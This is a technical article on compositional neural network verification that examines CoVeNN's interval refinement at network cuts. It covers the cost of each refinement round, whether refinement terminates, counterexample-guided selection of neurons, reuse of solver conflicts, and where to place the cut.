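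The algorithm suggests that some of the nine extra proofs may come from the verifier's search on the last sub-network and not from the tighter interface set. The version without refinement only compares the coarse output box with the property and then stops. The full version ends each round by running the verifier's full search on the last sub-network, which allows it to split cases. ResNet6 is some evidence against this explanation, because NeuralSAT's full search there proved no more than the initial check did. Running the full search on the last sub-network with the coarse box would settle the question, but the paper reports no such test.

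### How many neurons to refine in each round

CoVeNN has to prove two bounds for each selected neuron, so P = 128 means up to 256 bounds per cut and round. The team tried several settings on the same 140 problems, always with NeuralSAT and at most four rounds:

| P | F | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1/3 | 83 |
| 128 | best of 1/3 and 1/2 | 95 |
| 256 | 1/3 | 91 |
| 256 | 1/2 | 92 |

With 64 neurons, each round improves too little of the box. With 256, the box could become tighter, but the queries are so slow that CoVeNN often runs out of time first. Changing F made a difference of only one problem at both 128 and 256 neurons, as expected if the proposal mainly determines when the verifier stops.

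The 95 is slightly optimistic because the team chose the settings on the same problems used for the comparison. This hardly affects the main result, since even with the worst setting CoVeNN proved almost six times as many properties as NeuralSAT alone. But the best P probably depends on the width of the cut and the time available, so 128 may not suit other networks.

### Why the widest neurons may be the wrong ones

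CoVeNN selects neurons by the width of their interpolated intervals, but a wide interval may have little room for improvement or little influence on the output. Suppose two neurons, a and b, cross the cut, the last sub-network computes y = a + b, and the property is y ≤ 12. Let F be 1/2 and P be 1, so CoVeNN can refine only one neuron per round.

| Neuron | Coarse | Sampled | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|
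| a | −10 to 10 | −9 to 9 | −9.5 to 9.5 |
| b | −5 to 5 | −1 to 1 | −3 to 3 |

The coarse box allows y = 15. CoVeNN selects a, whose upper bound can never fall below 9, so y could still be 14. In the next round a is still the wider of the two, and CoVeNN selects it again. It never selects b, although reducing b's upper bound to 2 would prove the property at once.

A hidden-layer counterexample would help identify which neuron's interval to tighten first. For example, the verifier might return (10, 5), which exceeds the sampled maximum by 1 for a and by 4 for b. Multiplying each excess by the neuron's effect on the output, here 1 for both, ranks b first. Duong and colleagues propose this kind of feedback as future work, using counterexamples to find which dimensions of the interface set need tightening.

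Such feedback could also show when to stop. If every coordinate of a hidden counterexample at the first cut lies within its sampled range, no valid box can exclude it. The only useful options left are to use a different kind of interface set, divide X, or search for a real violation. This happens in the running example, where both neurons can reach 1, though not together, and the spurious point is (1, 1). CoVeNN has no such test, so if it split that network, it would use up its rounds and return "unknown".

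Proofs about the earlier sub-networks can also produce counterexamples. If the verifier refutes a proposed bound on N1, it has found a permitted input whose activation lies outside the proposed interval. The algorithm keeps only the number l. It could also widen the sampled range to include the new activation, making the next proposal more realistic.

One benefit of ignoring the property is that the refined boxes, like other facts about X and the early layers, remain valid when the property changes. The paper does not test reusing them across properties.

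### Properties that may be false

Of the 140 properties in the study, 98 were proved by at least one configuration. Nobody knows whether the other 42 are true. Because no property was known to be false, the experiment measures how often CoVeNN proves true properties but doesn't show how it behaves on false ones.

Given a false property, CoVeNN's algorithm would refine its interval assumptions until it reached a limit and then return "unknown". It would return the same answer for a true property if the boxes were too loose or the underlying verifier handled the property badly. A user who gets this answer cannot tell whether to run CoVeNN for longer or repair the network.

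CoVeNN uses the verifier NeuralSAT. According to its documentation, NeuralSAT returns "sat" with a counterexample when it disproves a property, and it uses several adversarial attacks to find counterexamples quickly. These attacks take much less memory than computing bounds for all inputs at once. CoVeNN could run them on the whole network before splitting it and then report at least the violations that are easy to find.

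### Later work on the same problem

No follow-up that adds counterexample feedback to CoVeNN seems to have appeared by late 2026. Duong's publication list, updated in February 2026, has two newer papers, both on other forms of robustness. In November, Ladner and colleagues cited CoVeNN and several other papers by the same group, on topics such as constrained abstract domains and reinforcement learning, but none of their titles suggests refinement at a cut. The most similar work is Li and colleagues' branching method, but it works inside αβ-CROWN on the whole network, so it has no interface set to tighten.

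Other researchers have reduced memory use directly. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents Scepter, a system whose peak GPU memory use is on average 1.32 times lower than that of auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for αβ-CROWN. This saving might make room for a few more residual blocks, but it would not replace splitting on the deepest networks. If 12 blocks need more than 24 GB and memory grows in proportion to depth, 36 blocks need more than 72 GB, or more than 54 GB after the saving.

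*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads the verifier's data over several accelerators, using techniques from the training of large models. In its example, the weights of a single layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs take about 4 GB before the verifier computes any bounds. This approach needs more hardware and has its own trade-offs between memory and accuracy, but it keeps the network whole, so no interface set can introduce spurious activations.

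## What refinement costs and when it stops

A split proof starts with queries that are each smaller than the original, but every round of refinement adds more queries, and together they can take longer than verifying the whole network at once. CoVeNN stops after four rounds or an hour, and on its deepest networks it apparently reached the time limit first.

### The cost of a round

A round has three parts: a query about N2 that returns a hidden counterexample, a realizability check on it, and queries about N1 that prove tighter bounds for the interface set. If the first two take times Q and C, and the round needs b bounds that take time B each, then k rounds take

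k · (Q + C + b · B)

The last term usually dominates, because a round needs only one query about N2 but often hundreds of bounds on N1.

CoVeNN makes no realizability checks, so C is zero. On ResNet36 it uses three sub-networks and refines the boxes at two cuts. With 128 neurons per cut and two bounds per neuron, four rounds require

2 × 128 × 2 × 4 = 2,048 bounds

If the verifier handles them one at a time, the one-hour limit allows about 1.8 seconds for each. That leaves no time for the gradient searches, the coarse boxes or the queries about the last sub-network.

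CoVeNN was probably slower than that. It completed about 10 rounds in total on the seven ResNet36 properties it failed to prove. If each of those runs used its full hour, a round took about 42 minutes, or 4.9 seconds for each of its 512 bounds. At that rate, four rounds would have taken 2.8 hours. Computing each bound took somewhat less than 4.9 seconds, because a round also includes other work.

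### What batching changes

The algorithm in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* sends the verifier all the selected bounds at a cut in one call, so four rounds on ResNet36 take 8 calls instead of 2,048. Batching the bounds helps because they share most of their computation.

DeepPoly bounds a layer by rewriting its linear constraints in terms of earlier and earlier layers. In *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhong, Ta and colleagues (2021) calculate that this takes on the order of N³ operations for each earlier layer if every layer has N neurons. The total for n layers therefore grows as n²N³.

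Suppose N1 has 20 fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons. Bounding all its hidden neurons takes about 200 billion multiplications, and each extra bound at the cut takes about 20 million. Computing 256 bounds separately, with the hidden neurons bounded again each time, would take about 51 trillion multiplications. Computing them in one batch, with the hidden neurons bounded once, takes about 205 billion, or 250 times fewer.

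The saving is much smaller when the bounds need case splits. Each bound then has its own search tree, and the call returns only when the verifier finishes the hardest bound or runs out of time. This may be why CoVeNN proved fewer properties with 256 neurons per round than with 128.

### When splitting beats a direct query

Suppose every query has to enumerate every activation pattern of its undecided neurons, with u1 of them in N1 and u2 in N2. The direct query has 2^(u1+u2) cases. A round with 256 bounds and one realizability check has 257 · 2^u1 + 2^u2 cases. For a total of 40 undecided neurons, the table shows how many rounds a split proof can run before it has enumerated more cases than the direct query.

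| Undecided in N1 | Undecided in N2 | Affordable rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 255 |
| 16 | 24 | 32,704 |
| 20 | 20 | 4,064 |
| 28 | 12 | 15 |
| 32 | 8 | 0 |

The best cut leaves N2 with eight more undecided neurons than N1, because each round makes 257 queries about N1 and one about N2, and 257 is about 2^8. If N2 has only eight undecided neurons, the first round alone takes more work than proving the property on the unsplit network.

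The actual numbers are much smaller than these because good verifiers skip most activation patterns. If a direct query needs only 50 cases, 257 extra queries would take more work than they save.

Splitting the network saves little computation if no query needs case splits. Zhong and colleagues calculate that bounding two equal halves takes half as many operations as bounding the whole network. X never changes, so the verifier can keep its bounds on N1's hidden neurons, but it must compute new bounds on N2 each time the interface set shrinks. Each recomputation takes a quarter of the operations needed to bound the whole network, so the saving is gone after two rounds of refinement, even without counting the new bounds at the cut.

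A verifier can free its memory between queries, so memory use depends on the largest single query, not on the total. A third of ResNet36's 1,032,000 neurons is 344,000, only slightly more than the 283,000 in ResNet6, which fitted on the card. It is far fewer than the 627,000 in ResNet12, which did not fit. When the direct query cannot run, a split proof is worthwhile however many rounds it takes, provided it finishes.

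### When refinement rebuilds the direct query

Refinement can also end up solving the original problem piece by piece, as checking every linear piece of N2 separately would. If the interface set has one piece for each activation pattern of N1, each piece needs its own query about N2, and the bounds that define the pieces must also be computed.

A verifier that merges neurons and then splits them again may also end up back at the original network. With poor heuristics, the whole process can take longer than verifying that network directly (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022, *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*).

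How much longer depends on how quickly the queries become harder. Suppose each query takes g times as long as the previous one, and the last takes as long as the direct query, D. The total is then at most

D · g / (g − 1)

If the time doubles at each step, the sequence takes at most twice as long as the direct query, but if it grows by only 10 percent, the sequence can take up to 11 times as long. Many small refinements are therefore a greater risk than a few large ones.

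### Whether refinement ends

With binary activations, refinement must end because there are only finitely many activations to block. A ReLU cut has infinitely many, but N2 has only finitely many linear pieces, so refinement can remove the bad part of one piece at a time:

1. Find a hidden counterexample, and record N2's activation pattern there and the output constraint it violates.
2. Run a region check on all activations in the interface set that have this pattern and violate this constraint.
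3. If some permitted input reaches the region, stop, because that input violates the property.
4. Otherwise, exclude the region from later queries about N2 and return to step 1.

Each combination of pattern and violated constraint can occur at most once, so there are at most as many rounds as combinations. If both solvers are complete and use exact arithmetic, the procedure always ends in a proof or a real counterexample. For y = 2h1 + h2 − ReLU(h1 − h2), which has two linear pieces, it takes at most two rounds. With 20 undecided neurons in N2, it could take 2^20 rounds for each output constraint, and every round includes a region check, which is NP-complete for deeper networks.

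Shrinking real-valued bounds may never end, even if every round makes progress. Suppose a neuron's true maximum is 1 and its coarse upper bound is 2. N2 outputs the neuron's value, and the property is that the output is at most 1. With F = 1/2, CoVeNN's formula proposes upper bounds of 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on. If the verifier stops as soon as it has proved each proposal, the bound after k rounds is 1 + 1/2^k, which never reaches 1, so the property is never proved. Rounding doesn't help, because a sound tool rounds upper bounds up. In 32-bit arithmetic the bound would get stuck at the first representable number above 1.

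If the output limit were 1.1, four rounds would be enough, since they would bring the bound down to 1.0625. A limit of 1.001 would take ten rounds. A four-round limit therefore makes the method incomplete even when the underlying verifier is complete, because refinement can stop with 1/16 of the original gap remaining when F = 1/2, or 1/81 when F = 1/3. If the property needs a tighter bound than that, CoVeNN returns "unknown" even though the property is true.

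In this example, a complete verifier could finish in one query if CoVeNN had it check the bound that N2 needs, which is 1, instead of a point partway there. With many neurons at the cut, it is harder to know which bounds to check, because different combinations may be enough.

### Reusing conflicts and search trees

Successive rounds involve very similar queries, but *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes that most current verifiers treat each task in isolation.

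In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) modified the verifier Marabou to record each combination of on and off neuron states that it rules out, called a conflict. In later queries, a SAT solver uses these conflicts to close branches early or to fix the states of more neurons. A conflict stays valid on the same network as long as the input set and the set of forbidden outputs each stay the same or shrink.

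The first test was to find the largest safe change to MNIST images, which takes a series of queries with different radii. The method cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35, and raised the number of images finished from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. In a second test, on controllers for spacecraft docking, Marabou divided the inputs whenever a query timed out. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92, excluding the 189 of 680 queries that needed no division and so could not benefit.

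Elsaleh and colleagues' condition shows which conflicts would carry over between queries in a split proof, though they did not test split proofs. Refinement shrinks the interface set without changing N2 or Y, so every conflict from one query about N2 remains valid in the next. If the interface set has to grow because the proof about N1 failed, the old conflicts may no longer be valid.

Conflicts are harder to reuse when proving bounds on N1. A proof that a neuron is at most 3.5 rules out values above 3.5, and a later proof that it is at most 3 must rule out more values, so conflicts from the first proof may not hold in the second. They may also not hold in proofs about other neurons, unless they follow from X alone.

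Reusing an old search tree can help in those cases. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines subproblems as robustness queries with a set of splitting constraints, and a verifier can start a new query from the subproblems where the last search ended. Together, these subproblems cover all of X, whichever bound the verifier is proving. The verifier has to check each subproblem again, but it doesn't have to find useful splits again.

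The code that computes bounds can also be reused. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* presents Scepter, a tool that generates code for one particular network and uses it for every subproblem. When both tools used the same input-splitting procedure, Scepter proved properties of quadrotor controllers that auto_LiRPA left unresolved. N1 and N2 also stay fixed throughout refinement, so generating code for each of them should help in the same way.

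### Carrying facts to a refined network

Residual reasoning, the method of Elboher and colleagues, applies when refinement changes the network itself. Suppose a verifier has merged two neurons and finds that no violation occurs when the merged neuron is on. If increasing that neuron's value raises the output, then after refinement splits it back into the original two, no violation can occur with both of them on, so the verifier can skip that case.

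This holds only if the two searches have made matching case splits elsewhere in the network, which the verifier has to check. The bookkeeping took 82 of the 885 seconds in an average run.

On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, residual reasoning reduced timeouts from 125 to 102 and the average number of search states from 7.2 to 5.6, compared with the same neuron-merging method without reuse. These figures do not compare it with a split proof or a direct query. A split proof would need less bookkeeping, because shrinking the interface set does not change the neurons in N2.

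### Making only some neurons exact

Incremental certificate learning, Gokavarapu's solver design, starts by relaxing every undecided ReLU. When the relaxation allows a violation, the solver runs the network on the corresponding input. If the real output is acceptable, the solver makes at least one of the ReLUs whose relaxed value was wrong exact and tries again. With n undecided neurons, there are at most n such refinements.

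In the running example with the limit lowered to 0.9, the relaxation allows a violation at x = 0, where both activations can be 0.5. If the solver makes h1 exact, it might next return x = 0.85, with h1 = 0.85 and h2 = 0.075. The real output is 0.85, so this counterexample is spurious too. Once h2 is also exact, only real violations remain, such as x = 0.95.

Gokavarapu also allows for a third outcome, in which every neuron has its correct value but the real output is acceptable. This cannot happen in exact arithmetic, because if all the values are correct, the solver has reproduced a real run of the network, including its forbidden output. The method therefore always reaches an answer if the solver does.

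A query with s exact neurons has up to 2^s cases. Making 20 neurons exact one at a time gives at most 2^21 − 1 cases in total, about twice the maximum for making all 20 exact at the start. The method could avoid many of these cases if a few exact neurons are enough, including in the bound queries about N1, but the paper reports no experiments.

### Constructing a counterexample from existing bounds

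Refinement guided by counterexamples needs a new counterexample in every round. An exact linear program would find the worst point of a relaxation, but Li and colleagues point out that linear programming solvers usually run on the CPU, while fast verifiers process thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU. They avoid the solver by using the signs of the coefficients in the verifier's linear bound to choose a corner of the input box.

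They compared neuron splitting guided by these corners with BaBSR, a rule that uses no counterexample:

| Network | BaBSR, mean time | With counterexamples, mean time |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 9.80 s | 7.07 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 25.18 s | 30.90 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 40.66 s | 29.37 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 8.53 s | 9.64 s |

On the Wide network, the median time fell from 4.39 to 3.04 seconds, so a few hard cases account for the higher mean. These figures show the effect of using counterexamples to choose the neuron. The experiment did not measure how much time the shortcut saves over linear programming. All the tests were on whole networks.

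Adding a linear constraint at a cut can exclude the corner that the shortcut returns. With only one such constraint, the worst remaining point is still easy to find by starting at the old corner and moving the coordinates one by one until the constraint holds, beginning with those that reduce the property violation least relative to their contribution toward satisfying the constraint. With many constraints, a linear program may be necessary.

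### Where to cut

A box around m neurons has 2m bounds, and bounding the sums and differences of all pairs adds 2m(m − 1) more. Halving the number of neurons at the cut therefore halves the first number and roughly quarters the second. In the CoVeNN autoencoders, the code layer has one channel, compared with 8 or 16 in the layers around it.

In the ResNets, every residual block outputs 32 channels, each with many neurons. The networks narrow only at the end, where 32 numbers enter the final linear layer. A cut there needs only 64 bounds, but it can be useless. It leaves N2 with no ReLUs, so finding a sufficient linear constraint means proving the original property on N1.

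CoVeNN tends to cut the network late, but a late cut leaves most of the undecided neurons in N1, where most of the queries run. An early cut makes those queries easier, but any looseness in the interface set can then grow through more layers.

Cutting just before a ReLU instead of just after it can also give a tighter bound. In the running example, the weighted sums before the ReLUs are z1 = x and z2 = −x, so the reachable set is a straight line instead of an L. Every input satisfies z1 + z2 ≤ 0, so at most one sum is positive. If N2 includes the ReLUs and computes the smaller of the two activations, its output under this constraint is always 0. With the cut after the ReLUs, linear constraints could prove only an upper bound of 0.5. The improvement comes from moving both ReLUs into N2, which makes the N2 query harder.

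Zhong and colleagues also end their blocks before a ReLU, because they found that ending after it takes more computation and does not improve accuracy. Their tool, BBPoly, bounds each block's outputs with linear functions of its inputs, which preserves some of the relationship between layers. It analysed networks with up to a million neurons in about an hour per image, while DeepPoly took about 40 hours for an image on an 18-layer ResNet.

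Such summaries are not always better than a box. In the paper's example, the block summary gives an output range of 1 to 6, the same as a plain box at the end of the block, while DeepPoly's full calculation gives 1 to 5.5.

### Refining again, moving the cut or verifying the whole network

Trying the direct query first makes sense if the whole network fits in memory. If it is unclear which approach is faster, a tool can alternate between the direct query and refinement in equal slices of time. Apart from the overhead of switching, it then takes at most about twice as long as the faster approach alone, and it is complete if the direct verifier is complete.

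If the direct query does not fit, the bound on N2's output is a rough guide to whether another round is worthwhile. Suppose the property limits the output to 1.3, and the largest output N2 can produce on the interface set falls from 2.0 to 1.6 and then to 1.4. Each improvement is half the previous one, so the next values should be about 1.3 and 1.25, approaching 1.2. One more round may be enough. If the limit were 1.1, this kind of refinement would probably never reach it. The forecast can be wrong, because the bound can drop suddenly when a neuron in N2 becomes decided.

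When the bound levels off too high, the latest hidden counterexample can help identify what to change. If it lies outside the convex hull of the reachable set, a linear constraint can remove it. Otherwise, the options are to divide X, use an interface set with several pieces, or move the cut.

An earlier cut is a good choice when the queries about N1 take most of the time. The verifier already has bounds for N1's hidden layers, so it has a coarse box for the new cut without further computation. A later cut is better when N2 magnifies small errors in the interface set, provided the larger N1 still fits in memory. In either case N2 becomes a different network, and conflicts learned about the old one don't automatically carry over.
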